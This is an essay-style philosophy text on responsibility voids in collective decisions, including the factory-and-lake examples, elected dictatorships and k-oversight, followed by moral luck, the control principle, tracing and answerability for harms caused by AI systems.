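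An individualist will ask who chose the procedure. If parliament imposed it, it is no evidence that the court had control, and if the judges adopted it, perhaps they were the ones with control. Stronger evidence would come from cases like those Hess describes, in which a procedure changes gradually in response to its results without anyone deciding that it should. An individualist could still trace each small change to somebody, but that person might not have foreseen the combined effect of the changes.

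We could also change the people and keep the procedure. Suppose half of the nursing home's staff left, and their replacements disapproved of sedating residents but were all doing it within a month. That would be good evidence that the home's arrangements mattered more than the attitudes of its staff. If the sedation stopped as soon as the new staff arrived, the individualist would have the better explanation.

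Even if everyone agreed on the results, some people would still disagree about whether the rota caused the sedation. Those who think a cause must produce its effect will say that the nurses sedated the residents and the rota did nothing, while those who think a cause need only make a difference will count the rota as one. To settle this, philosophers would need to agree on what causation is at the level of organisations, and they don't yet agree on what it is even for minds and brains.

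A hospital inquiry can ask whether the same technician, just as careless, could have put the wrong strength of morphine on the menu if the software had required a second person's code. If not, the report should mention the missing safeguard. Before concluding that the hospital had control, the inquiry would also need to know whether earlier warnings could have led the hospital to add one.

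## Outcomes that no single member could have prevented

Sometimes several people together cause a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. If responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome, none of them is responsible for the harm. Blaming a group agent instead is possible only if one exists, and often there are only several people, each making a choice that seemed reasonable enough.

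### Three factories and three lakes

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) adapts an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Three factories stand among three lakes, and each must dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes it can reach. Factory 1 can use Lake A or B, Factory 2 can use B or C, and Factory 3 can use C or A. The fish in a lake survive one load but not two.

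There are eight ways to dump the loads. In two of them, every load goes into a different lake and all the fish live. In the other six, two loads end up in the same lake.

Suppose the managers choose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices. Whichever lake Factory 1 uses, the other two factories might both use C. Likewise, Factory 2 can't prevent the others from both using A, and Factory 3 can't prevent the others from both using B. So none has a safe strategy, and if fish die, none is responsible by the strict definition.

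This depends on counting the death of fish in any lake as the harm. If Factories 1 and 2 both use Lake B, either could have saved the fish there by using another lake. But as far as that factory's manager knew, this might have killed the fish in the other lake instead, so Mohsen and Naumov don't count it as preventing the harm.

Now suppose the factories take turns, in numerical order, and each manager sees what the earlier ones did.

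| Factory 1 uses | Factory 2 uses | What Factory 3 can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Save all the fish by using C |
| A | C | Nothing, since A and C each have a load already |
| B | B | Nothing, since the fish in B are already dead |
| B | C | Save all the fish by using A |

In the top and bottom rows, Factory 3 has the power to prevent the harm when its turn comes, so it is responsible if fish die. In the middle rows, it is too late for Factory 3 to prevent the harm. Factory 2 made the deaths unavoidable but never had the power to prevent them, because Factory 3 could still have chosen badly even if Factory 2 had chosen well. Each middle row is therefore a responsibility void, which is an outcome that no single member, at any point on the way to it, had a strategy to rule out. Taking turns reduces the number of harmful combinations that are voids from six to four.

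Whether any one member could have prevented an outcome can depend on the order in which members act. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, which must field a man and a woman in the same colour. Each dancer has costumes in three colours. If they all dress without consulting, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann dresses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible if the team is disqualified. If she dresses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. In other cases, such as the clemency petition that both a board and a governor must approve, no order removes every responsibility void.

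Another remedy is to put Factories 2 and 3 under one owner, who can wait for Factory 1 to choose a lake and then send their loads to the other two. The owner could always have prevented the harm, so there are no voids. Putting Factories 1 and 2 under one owner doesn't have this effect, because Factory 3 moves last and can still cause the harm whatever that owner does.

The strict definition has an odd result in that second arrangement. The owner of Factories 1 and 2 could deliberately kill the fish in Lake B by sending both loads there and still not count as responsible for killing them, because it could never have guaranteed that all the fish would live.

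### Elected dictators

Putting the right owner in charge of the right factories removes the void, but that owner can then decide whether the fish survive, whatever anyone else does. Naumov and Tao prove that this is the only way to remove voids from Yes-or-No decisions in which everyone can see the earlier moves. Such a mechanism has no voids exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, meaning that every path through the tree passes a point at which some agent is a dictator, able to guarantee either outcome. Different paths may have different dictators. The dictatorship is called "elected" because earlier moves can determine who gets this power, even if there is no election.

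Their example of a mechanism that falls short is a Senate with only two senators, who vote by paper ballot. If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, the Vice President breaks the tie, and is then a dictator and responsible for the outcome. But if both senators vote No, neither could have guaranteed a Yes, since the other might still have voted No and left the decision to the Vice President. The same holds if both vote Yes, so there is a void exactly when the senators are unanimous.

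Suppose a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by majority on paper ballots. No committee member can guarantee a result, but the dean could have guaranteed either one by deciding herself, so she is responsible for whatever the committee does. This seems fair, though it means that administrators can't escape responsibility for unpopular decisions by delegating them in this way.

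An elected dictatorship has no voids because the dictator on each path could have chosen the opposite outcome. The converse, that only elected dictatorships have no voids, is more surprising, but we can sketch a proof.

If a mechanism has no voids, somebody is responsible for the outcome of every path, so each path has a first point at which someone can guarantee an outcome. Suppose Dana can guarantee a Yes there. If she can also guarantee a No, she is a dictator. If she can't, nobody else can either, because one agent can never guarantee No where another can guarantee Yes. Now suppose Dana makes a move that keeps her Yes guaranteed. At least one of the points that could follow must still leave her unable to guarantee a No, since otherwise she could have guaranteed it by making that move. The same reasoning applies at that point and at each later one, so some path ends in a Yes that nobody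 was ever in a position to prevent. That outcome is a void, which contradicts the assumption that there are none, so Dana must be a dictator.

The theorem fails when there are three possible outcomes, which makes it less alarming. In the menu example, Alice strikes off one of three dishes before Bob orders. Bob could have prevented whichever dish arrives, so there is no void, even though neither of them can guarantee each of the three.

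It also needs adjusting when people lack information. If responsibility requires knowing which move would have worked, a mechanism without voids must still give someone on each path the power to guarantee either outcome, but that person need only know how to use that power for one outcome. Having such a person on every path doesn't rule out voids. Suppose Bob may concede the council seat to Alice instead of drawing a straw. He can guarantee either result, but he only knows how to make Alice win. If he draws the short straw, Alice gets the seat and nobody knew how to prevent it.

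Naumov and Tao want somebody to be responsible for every outcome, including the good ones. The two-key missile system has no dictator, and it leaves a void only when the missiles aren't launched. If we only need someone to be responsible when things go wrong, we don't need a dictator. Jiang and Naumov likewise warn against concluding from such theorems that only degenerate procedures can avoid voids.

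### Doing one's best to prevent it

In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, three people vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat. The majority decides, and all three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death. They use the case to show that none of the three voters is responsible under two formal definitions, one based on the power to prevent an outcome and the other on seeing to it. Yet surely all three are responsible, because each could have voted to spare the cat, which would have given it a better chance and could not have made things worse.

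Several writers therefore ask whether a person did what was most likely to avoid the harm, rather than whether she could have ruled it out. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold someone responsible for a feature of an outcome if she is an autonomous agent, her conduct contributed causally to it, and she had another option that was less likely to contribute. To contribute, her action must be a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together enough for the result. Any two votes were enough to kill the cat, and each vote was a necessary part of some such pair, so all three people contributed.

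This definition removes the void in the cat case but leaves other voids. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places out of two equally likely ones. Neither had an option with a smaller chance of failure, so on Braham and van Hees's account neither is responsible for the failure to meet.

The definition also doesn't help with the three factories when they act at once. Suppose each manager thinks the others are equally likely to use either of their lakes. Factory 1 then has a one in four chance of avoiding the harm whether it uses A or B, and the same is true of the other factories with their own lakes. None of them could have done better, so the void remains even on this more demanding view of what people owe.

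Braham and van Hees identify a second way in which responsibility can be lacking. A hiring committee has to choose between Alice, Ben and Charlie. Alice and Ben work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice helped to produce the tie, and could have made the hiring of a social choice theorist less likely by voting for Charlie. She is therefore responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the appointment.

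They call this fragmentation, and their main result is that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can avoid voids only if it allows fragmentation. They compare a void to a "loophole in our morality", but fragmentation seems a much smaller problem. If someone later accuses the department of preferring men, it helps to know that the member who voted for Alice had no part in that. It would be worse if everyone could point to some harmless feature as the only thing they were responsible for.

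Naumov and Tao contrast their theorem with work by Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte, who also ask whether people did their best to avoid an outcome but don't assume that those people can assign probabilities to what others will do. Duijf and Van De Putte study committees that vote on several questions and let the answers determine the decision, as the court does in the discursive dilemma. The surest way for a judge to avoid holding the man liable is to vote No on both questions, whatever she believes. None of the three judges did this, so all three share responsibility for the verdict. This assumes that a judge may vote against her honest opinion. Many people would say she must never do that, and if honesty leaves her only one permissible vote, the responsibility void returns.

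Voids can arise even when members may vote however they like. In a simplified version of an example from Duijf and Van De Putte, a committee votes on whether a subsidy would produce a grain surplus and whether the country needs one. It approves the subsidy if the two majority answers match. A member who wants to block the subsidy has no vote that is safest in every case. A Yes on the first question helps block it if the majority on the second is No, but helps pass it if that majority is Yes. Any vote would be a good choice given some way the others might vote, so if the committee approves a disastrous subsidy, nobody can be shown to have done less than their best to stop it. They prove that this can't happen if a Yes on a given question always pushes the decision in the same direction.

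### Requiring more than one person who could have stopped it

A safety engineer may want more than one person to have the power to prevent a harm. Mohsen and Naumov say that a mechanism has k-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents are responsible in the strict sense. A mechanism with one-oversight has no responsibility voids for harmful outcomes. With two-oversight, a single careless or malicious agent can't bring about the harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it.

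They extend the example to six factories, which act in order. Factories 4, 5 and 6 can reach the same lakes as Factories 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so four factories can reach each lake. Because environmental standards have improved, the fish in a lake now die only if all four use it. If one AI system directs all six factories, it can always spread the loads across the lakes, and it alone is responsible if fish die.

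Suppose instead that one system directs Factories 1 to 3 and another directs Factories 4 to 6. The system that goes first can put one load in each lake, after which no lake can receive more than three. The other system can guarantee the same by spreading its own loads this way. Each system on its own could have prevented any deaths, so both are responsible if fish die.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions among agents gives *k*-oversight, then some division among only *k* agents does too. They also give an efficient way to find such a division. The method assigns a number to every point in the decision.

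- A point gets 0 if harm has occurred or is now inevitable.
- A point gets 1 if it didn't get 0 and either some move from it leads to a point numbered 0, or every move leads to a point numbered 0 or 1.
- Higher numbers follow in the same way, and a point that never gets a number is one from which harm is impossible.

The number is in effect a count of the avoidable mistakes that separate a point from the harm. It never falls by more than one in a single move, and at any point above 0, some move doesn't lower it. If the starting point has the number *k*, we can give one agent all the points numbered 1, another all those numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. Any path to harm steps down through all these numbers, and at each step the agent in charge could have made a move that didn't lower the number. So each of the *k* agents could have prevented the harm.

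In the original three-factory case, the starting point gets a value of 1 because a single bad choice by Factory 2 or Factory 3 can be enough. No division of those decisions can make two owners responsible for every death.

For the six factories, the starting point gets 3, which is better than the arrangement with two systems achieves. One way to use this is to give Factories 1 to 3 a single owner and each of the others its own, making four owners in all. If the fish in a lake die, the first owner could have spread the early loads, and the two later owners who used that lake could each have gone elsewhere. The theorem guarantees an arrangement with three owners, but it divides up points in the tree, so a factory's owner may depend on where the earlier loads went, which a company might find hard to organise.

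In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) treat shared responsibility as a flaw, because people who share it can blame one another or leave the work to someone else. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress then fails to override the veto, each could have made the bill law, and each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao prove that when agents act in turn and see all earlier moves, the only mechanisms that never make two agents responsible at once are elected dictatorships. With two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

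These papers disagree mainly about what responsibility is for. Having many people who could stop a harm helps to prevent it, but once the harm has happened, it is easier to deal with one person. Extra safeguards can also make each person less careful. The formal results don't show by how much, because they describe what agents could do and not how likely they are to do it. The technician in the morphine case might have been more likely to skip the second check if he thought a pharmacist was watching every pump.

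### Measuring responsibility by degrees

The strict definition makes responsibility all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that depends on how far a person's action was from being decisive. If N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on her action, her degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). If her action was not a cause, it is 0.

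Suppose eleven people elect a chair by majority vote. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result by switching, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five others would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so N is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the vote on the cat, one other person would have had to switch first, so N is 1 and each of the three has a degree of 1/2.

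None of these votes leaves a responsibility void. Chockler (2016) adds, in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people in experiments divide responsibility.

The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and a little under 2 in the unanimous one, so their total isn't fixed. For settings where chance plays a part, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value. This is a method from game theory for dividing a total among players according to what each adds to the groups they might join. If we apply it to the elections with a total of 1, each of the six voters in the close one gets 1/6 and each of the eleven in the unanimous one gets 1/11. Dividing a fixed total suits a bill for damages better than it suits blame,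 since a murderer is no less guilty for having had more accomplices.

A high degree of responsibility also doesn't imply fault. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what she knows, which is 1/10 for each shooter. They note that both measures leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter to moral responsibility. We can therefore use the measures to judge how close each person's action came to being decisive, but not whether anyone should have acted differently.

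In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) keep the strict definition and look for someone responsible for the void itself. If a conference paper goes unread, the reviewer assigned to it is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the person who should have assigned a reviewer is responsible for there being no responsible reviewer. In the three-lakes case with turns, the person responsible for the void is the manager of Factory 2, because she could have acted so that Factory 3 would be responsible if any fish died. They prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, repeating this idea up to *n* times will always find someone responsible.

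The result for Factory 2 seems right, but the reason for it is strange. Factory 2 did wrong by dooming the fish, and leaving someone else to take the blame would hardly be a defence. The idea fits the conference example better, because assigning reviewers is somebody's job.

### Strangers who could have acted together

People who could prevent an outcome only by acting together often have neither a decision procedure nor a fixed set of choices. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible. She imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another. None could safely stop the attacker alone, but a few could together. Held thought the strangers can be responsible for not acting if what they should do is obvious to any reasonable person.

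In Held's other case, the right way to act isn't obvious. A man is trapped under a collapsed building, and he dies because the passers-by can't agree on how to free him. Held doubted that they were responsible for failing to use the right method, but she thought they could be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one.

Frank Hindriks gives the duty to organise to each person, which avoids the difficulty of explaining how a collection that can't deliberate could have one. He thinks someone who can't prevent a harm alone may still have a duty to join forces, which means approaching others, persuading them to help and then doing her part. A passenger in the subway doesn't control whether the attack stops, but she controls whether she calls out to the man beside her. If she calls out and everybody ignores her, she has done what she could, but if all the passengers stare at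 their phones, each has failed in their own duty.

This largely explains why it seems wrong to excuse the passengers, but it doesn't quite make any of them responsible for the victim's injuries. Like John, who didn't try to save the drowning child when there were sharks in the water, a passenger might be to blame for not trying even if trying would have failed. The duty also applies only to people who can communicate with one another. The factory managers should have telephoned each other before dumping if they could, but they had no such duty if each had to act at once and alone.

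Gunnar Björnsson defends joint responsibility even among people who have no individual control and don't know that the others exist. He thinks we hold people jointly responsible for an outcome when their attitudes explain it in the right way, for instance when something bad happened because they didn't care enough. Suppose three households each pour leftover solvent into a lake to avoid a trip to the dump, and any two households' solvent is enough to kill the fish. No single household could have saved the fish. But the fish died because the households didn't care about them, and that seems a good reason to hold all three responsible.

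Mohsen and Naumov's factories, by contrast, had to dump their loads somewhere, and their managers may have cared a great deal about the fish. If so, the fish died because of bad luck and poor coordination, and Björnsson's account gives us no reason to blame the managers.

The households, or much larger sets of people, might still be responsible as a group. Stephanie Collins considers the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of floating plastic to which countless people and firms have contributed. No one of them made a difference to whether it exists, but plastic users together did. Collins therefore accepts that plastic users as a whole caused the patch, using the difference-making account of causes that List applies to companies. But she denies that they are to blame or have a duty to clean it up as a whole, because a collection of people with no way of making decisions together can't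 respond to moral reasons.

Collins is also reluctant to blame a looser group with a shared aim, such as the plastics lobby, as a group. Its members react to each other's moves, but the group has no procedure for making decisions of its own. Each member can still be to blame for joining and encouraging a group that does harm. She holds that only an organisation with a decision procedure can itself bear blame or duties, and like List, she requires that the procedure be open to moral reasons.

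### Whether a void needs filling

Those who think a responsibility void is a moral defect worry that people have less reason to avoid an outcome if nobody will be responsible for it, and that they may even design procedures so that nobody is. Others think most voids arise only because the strict definition of responsibility requires that a person could have been sure of preventing the outcome, a position committee members are almost never in. Collectivists may see a void as evidence that the group itself is responsible.

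The cat case supports the view that the definition is at fault. Each voter had a plainly better option, and we don't need a group agent to explain why they are to blame. The same is true of the households with their solvent and, to some extent, the subway passengers. It would be a mistake to reorganise a committee, or put a dictator in charge of it, just to make its members responsible for their votes, because they already are.

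The case is harder when the factories act at once. Their managers have no reason to prefer one lake to the other, so a fair rule must treat the two choices alike. It must either clear a manager whichever lake she chooses, which leaves a void, or hold her responsible either way. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) lists, as one possible requirement for a measure of responsibility, that everyone should have some way of acting that is guaranteed to keep them free of responsibility. That seems reasonable, and here it favours accepting the void. If all the managers did as well as they could, none of them is to blame.

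The same paper distinguishes the requirement that every bad outcome have some individual responsible for it from the weaker requirement that some group be responsible. The three factories together could have saved the fish, so the strict definition makes them responsible as a set. But the definition is too easily satisfied for this to support collectivism, because it also gives ten strangers in a railway carriage the power to overpower the guard. To show that a group is responsible in the sense List and Collins have in mind, we would need evidence that it had a procedure capable of responding to reasons, and a void does not show that it had one.

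Real disasters seldom leave no one responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reports that philosophers have discussed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash as possible cases in which individuals were responsible, but not to a degree that seemed to match the harm. As in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the company may bear the remaining responsibility, or small faults may have had terrible results.

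An outcome for which nobody is to blame can still be a good reason to change the procedure. A regulator who learned that three factories were choosing lakes blindly could assign each factory its own lake, and the fish would be safe as long as everyone complied. If a manager then used the wrong lake and fish died, it would be easy to tell who was at fault. If the regulator had known about the danger for years and done nothing, the regulator might be to blame even if the managers were not.

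## Whether responsibility requires control

Many people want the technician dismissed, but they would have settled for a reprimand if a kink in the line had stopped the morphine. Whether the line kinked had nothing to do with him, so they seem to blame him partly for something he didn't control.

This conflicts with the control principle, which most people find obvious when they first hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) presents it as the principle that we may morally judge people only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things under their control. It follows that we shouldn't judge two people differently if they differ only in ways neither controls. The principle fits many cases. For example, you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes when you find out that someone pushed her.

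### Two reckless drivers

Suppose two men drive home down the same street at twice the speed limit while reading messages on their phones. A child runs out in front of the first man, and he kills her. The second man gets home without incident. The control principle implies that they are equally to blame, since neither controlled whether a child ran out. But almost everyone blames the first man more, and he will probably blame himself more too.

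In a 1979 essay that began as a reply to Bernard Williams, Thomas Nagel argued that everyday judgements like these commit us to moral luck. Moral luck occurs when we correctly judge someone for something even though a significant part of it depends on factors beyond her control. Adam Smith had claimed that praise and blame ultimately belong to the intention, which would make the two drivers equally blameworthy. Nagel answered that luck affects intentions as well, and he distinguished four kinds of moral luck.

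- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out, such as whether a child runs into the road.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is people who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany, but who might have led decent lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929.
- Constitutive luck is luck in what kind of person one is. If the first driver is impatient, his genes and upbringing had a lot to do with it.
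- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. This is the old problem of free will, and some philosophers think it adds nothing to circumstantial and constitutive luck.

If we discount each kind of luck in turn, we first stop judging the driver for the death, then for his decision to speed (which he could not have made without a car), and then for the impatience behind it. Nagel thought that what we could fairly judge would shrink to an "extensionless point", and that in a sense the problem had no solution.

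### Judging both drivers alike

One response is to apply the principle at least to results and say that the two drivers are equally to blame. Those who take this view have to explain why hardly anyone treats the drivers as equally to blame.

Defenders of the control principle can say that we judge people by what happened because we seldom know how careless they were. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found some support for this in experiments. When people compared two versions of a story that differed only in how it ended, they tended to judge the agents equally blameworthy. People who read only one version blamed the agent more if the ending was worse, but almost entirely because they also thought the agent had been more negligent. So most people may accept the control principle when they think about it, though that doesn't make it true.

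We may also confuse how bad the driver should feel with how much blame he deserves. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander, however sorry, doesn't feel. We would be disturbed if he didn't feel it, and just as disturbed if the reckless driver who killed someone felt no worse than the one who got home safely. Critics reply that we not only want the reckless driver who killed someone to feel worse but also judge him to be more blameworthy.

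David Enoch supports equal blame by comparing moral choices to a basketball coach's choice of who will take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether the coach chose rationally, given what she knew, without waiting to see whether the ball goes in. It seems we could judge the morality of a choice in the same way.

But the principle doesn't tell us how much blame the two drivers should get. If both deserve the blame people now give the one who killed a child, so does nearly everyone who has ever sped while reading a message. If both deserve only the blame people now give the one who got home, we should treat someone who has killed a child much as we treat any other speeding driver. Henning Jensen accepts that the two are equally culpable but thinks there are practical reasons to go easier on the lucky one. Everyone takes some risks, and people could hardly function if others blamed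 them for each one as though it had ended in disaster.

### Responsible for more, or more responsible

Michael Zimmerman also keeps the control principle, but he separates what a person is responsible for (the scope of her responsibility) from how responsible she is (its degree). The first driver is responsible for more things than the second, since he is responsible for a death as well as for dangerous driving, but the two are responsible to the same degree.

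This seems to describe the drivers well. The child's parents can truthfully say that one driver is responsible for her death and the other isn't, and nobody has to claim that where she ran made the first driver a worse man.

Zimmerman goes much further and holds that people can be blameworthy because of what they would freely have done. Suppose George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg would have shot Henrik for similar insults, but he is deaf and didn't hear them. On Zimmerman's view, Georg is just as blameworthy as George. The degree of his responsibility is the same, although it has no scope because he shot nobody.

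Critics doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would freely have done, and that a person can be responsible without being responsible for anything. Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who lives in a peaceful utopia and has never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny, so she would have collaborated if she had lived under something like the Nazis. It is hard to believe that she is as culpable as people who actually collaborated. Zimmerman concedes that he can't eliminate luck altogether. If Georg had been gentle by nature, and this trait were essential to who he was, it would make no sense to blame him for what he would have done without it.

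Philip Swenson has a less drastic way of making circumstantial luck seem fair. Alice finds a drowning child while walking by a river and rescues him. Claire takes a similar walk and meets nobody, though she would probably have done the same. Alice gets credit that Claire had no chance to earn, but Alice also risked deserving blame. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that she would rescue the child and deserve 10 units of praise, and a 10 percent chance that she would fail to rescue him and deserve 90 units of blame. Her expected balance of praise over blame was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. This result depends heavily on the numbers, however. If failing to rescue the child deserved only 50 units of blame, Alice's expected balance would have been 4 units higher than Claire's before Alice did anything.

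### Giving the principle up

Michael Moore trusts our judgement of the first driver and rejects the principle. He argues that we resent people more when they succeed in causing harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves, because those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks the principle sounds right only because we confuse it with something else. Suppose two gunmen fire at their victims in the same way, and a freak wind deflects the second man's bullet. We wouldn't ordinarily say that the first man was lucky to hit his target, or that he lacked control over the killing because he didn't control the wind.

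Moore seems right about how people use the word "control". On Fischer and Ravizza's account, which they designed with Frankfurt's cases in mind, the first driver had guidance control over the child's death. He would have slowed down if he had seen a police car, and then the child would have lived. So someone can believe that people are responsible only for what they control and still hold him responsible for the death. The control principle is stricter because it also rules out any difference in blame that comes from something outside a person's control.

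Margaret Urban Walker doubts that we would want to live by the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. We rely on our friends to help when we fall ill, though they have no control over whether we do, and someone who lived by the principle would be a poor friend. Defenders of the principle can reply that she would still have a duty to become the sort of person who will help if the need arises.

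Those who reject the principle also need to explain how a man can deserve more blame because a child ran into the road. The obvious answer is that he caused her death, but degrees of causation are hard to compare. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same time. In one version, either bullet would have killed him, and in another it took both. Sara Bernstein suggests that someone who contributes more to an outcome is more responsible for it, but philosophers with different theories of causation disagree about which version has each assassin contributing more. Matthew Talbert finds it implausible that we need a theory of causation to know how blameworthy the assassins are. He concludes that results don't affect how blameworthy anyone is, though they may affect what someone is responsible for. His view is close to what Zimmerman says about the drivers, and we can accept it without agreeing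 with Zimmerman about Georg.

### Tracing blame to an earlier time

People sometimes do harm after they have lost control, and we blame them anyway. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at his friend Kevin's party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. By then he could not avoid the accident, but he had indirect control over it, and everyone knows, or should know, that drinking impairs driving. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing his responsibility for the accident on something he did while he still had control. Tracing lets us blame him and still hold that responsibility requires control.

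Tracing works only if, at the earlier time, the person had control and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem well suited to tracing fail the foresight condition. In one of his examples, a middle manager named Jeff lays off long-serving employees rudely and insensitively. Vargas describes Jeff as such a habitual jerk that he can no longer control this behavior. Jeff became a jerk on purpose at 15, after noticing that jerks had more success with girls, but at that age he could not have foreseen that he would one day lay people off. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine our idea of what people must know to be responsible, or accept that we are responsible less often than we suppose.

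Fischer and Tognazzini aren't convinced that Jeff has lost control, since we usually assume that even a thorough jerk could behave better. But even if he has, they think his responsibility can still be traced to his choices at 15. He couldn't have foreseen then that he would lay off these employees on this day, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and they think that is enough. Vargas had suggested changing the story so that Jeff thought he was only becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff should still have expected to treat people badly.

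They answer Vargas's other cases differently. Paulina takes her two-year-old son to a park in Florida and freezes when an alligator attacks him, because of an old fear of reptiles that she never sought therapy for. If she couldn't move, they say, she isn't to blame, so there is no blame to trace. Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, tosses his young niece in the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. He is to blame for her broken leg because he could have foreseen that he might drop her. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, likewise argues that tracing looks much less problematic once we examine the knowledge condition closely.

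The reply about Jeff depends on how broadly we may describe the outcome. Any 15-year-old can foresee that he will someday hurt somebody somehow, so if the description is broad enough, everything he later does wrong was foreseeable. It would be better to require that the person could have foreseen the kind of harm that made the earlier choice wrong. It was wrong for Dan to get drunk before driving because drunk drivers hit people, and it was wrong for the technician to get into the habit of skipping checks because that is how patients get wrong doses. Neither needed to foresee a particular victim. If Jeff only wanted to be cool, it is less clear what he did wrong at 15. One compromise would be to require foresight in cases like Dan's but not when someone is forming his character.

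### Anger and forgotten birthdays

Tracing can't account for a person's responsibility if the person had no control at any earlier time. Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, argues that we can be to blame for states of mind we never chose. If a man's anger at his brother is senseless or out of all proportion, he is to blame for being angry, whether or not he acts on it. Adams says the same about racist attitudes. But he thinks we are directly responsible only for states of mind in which we respond to information rich enough for us to appreciate what those states are about and why it matters morally. A man who despises colleagues he has worked with for years probably meets this condition, but a screaming baby doesn't.

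Angela Smith holds the related view that people are responsible for attitudes that reflect their judgements about what matters, because it makes sense to ask them to defend those judgements. A woman who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't choose to forget, but her friend may reasonably take it as a sign of how little she cares. It would make no sense to ask her to justify a headache, even if she could have avoided it by drinking less the night before.

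In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy calls such accounts attributionist and contrasts them with volitionist accounts, which require choice. A volitionist can say that a man's racist attitudes show that he is a bad person, but that we should blame him only for what he does because of them and for not trying to change. She might add that blaming him for the attitudes themselves would be no different from calling a dog vicious. Smith can reply that we can ask the man, unlike a dog, to justify his attitudes.

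Part of this dispute is about what counts as control. Anger usually responds to reasons. For example, a man's anger at his brother fades when he learns that his brother didn't take the money. If responding to reasons is enough for control, he has some control over his anger even though he can't decide to stop feeling it. A harder case is a man whose upbringing has left him with a contempt that no evidence can change. Adams would presumably blame him as long as he knows enough about the people he despises. A defender of the control principle would say he has had bad constitutive luck.

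### The faultless lorry driver

Few people think Williams's lorry driver is to blame for the child's death. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the driver is still responsible in the sense that he must answer for it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability and uses it to explain who is responsible for harm caused by AI systems. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind.

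The lorry driver may have fully met his obligation, but he is still answerable because all drivers must guard against accidents and he caused one. The child's parents may ask him to explain himself, and he owes them an answer. If everyone knows he wasn't at fault, it may be enough to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

Kiener bases his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it favours. If a father can't take his children to the beach today, he has reason to do the next best thing, perhaps taking them tomorrow. The lorry driver can't undo the child's death, but he can face her parents and assure them that he took care. It would be callous to tell them that her death was bad luck and nothing to do with him.

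David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the death doesn't reflect any judgement that the driver should revise. Shoemaker also argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that an unforeseeable accident doesn't give them one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts Kiener's reply, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to respond to those reasons when the accident happened, but he had an earlier chance to take precautions, and taking precautions is a way of responding to them.

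Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument and offers his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes. One could instead say that causing a death gives the driver a new duty to explain himself without making him responsible for the death. The parents would be entitled to the same conversation on both views. Since being answerable doesn't imply being to blame, a defender of the control principle could accept Kiener's view and apply the principle only to blame.

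The law often makes people liable without fault. Under strict liability, a court can convict someone or make her pay for what she did, whatever her state of mind. Showing that she took care doesn't help her, though it can free Kiener's driver from blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for certain wrongs employees commit at work, as the hospital might for the technician's mistake.

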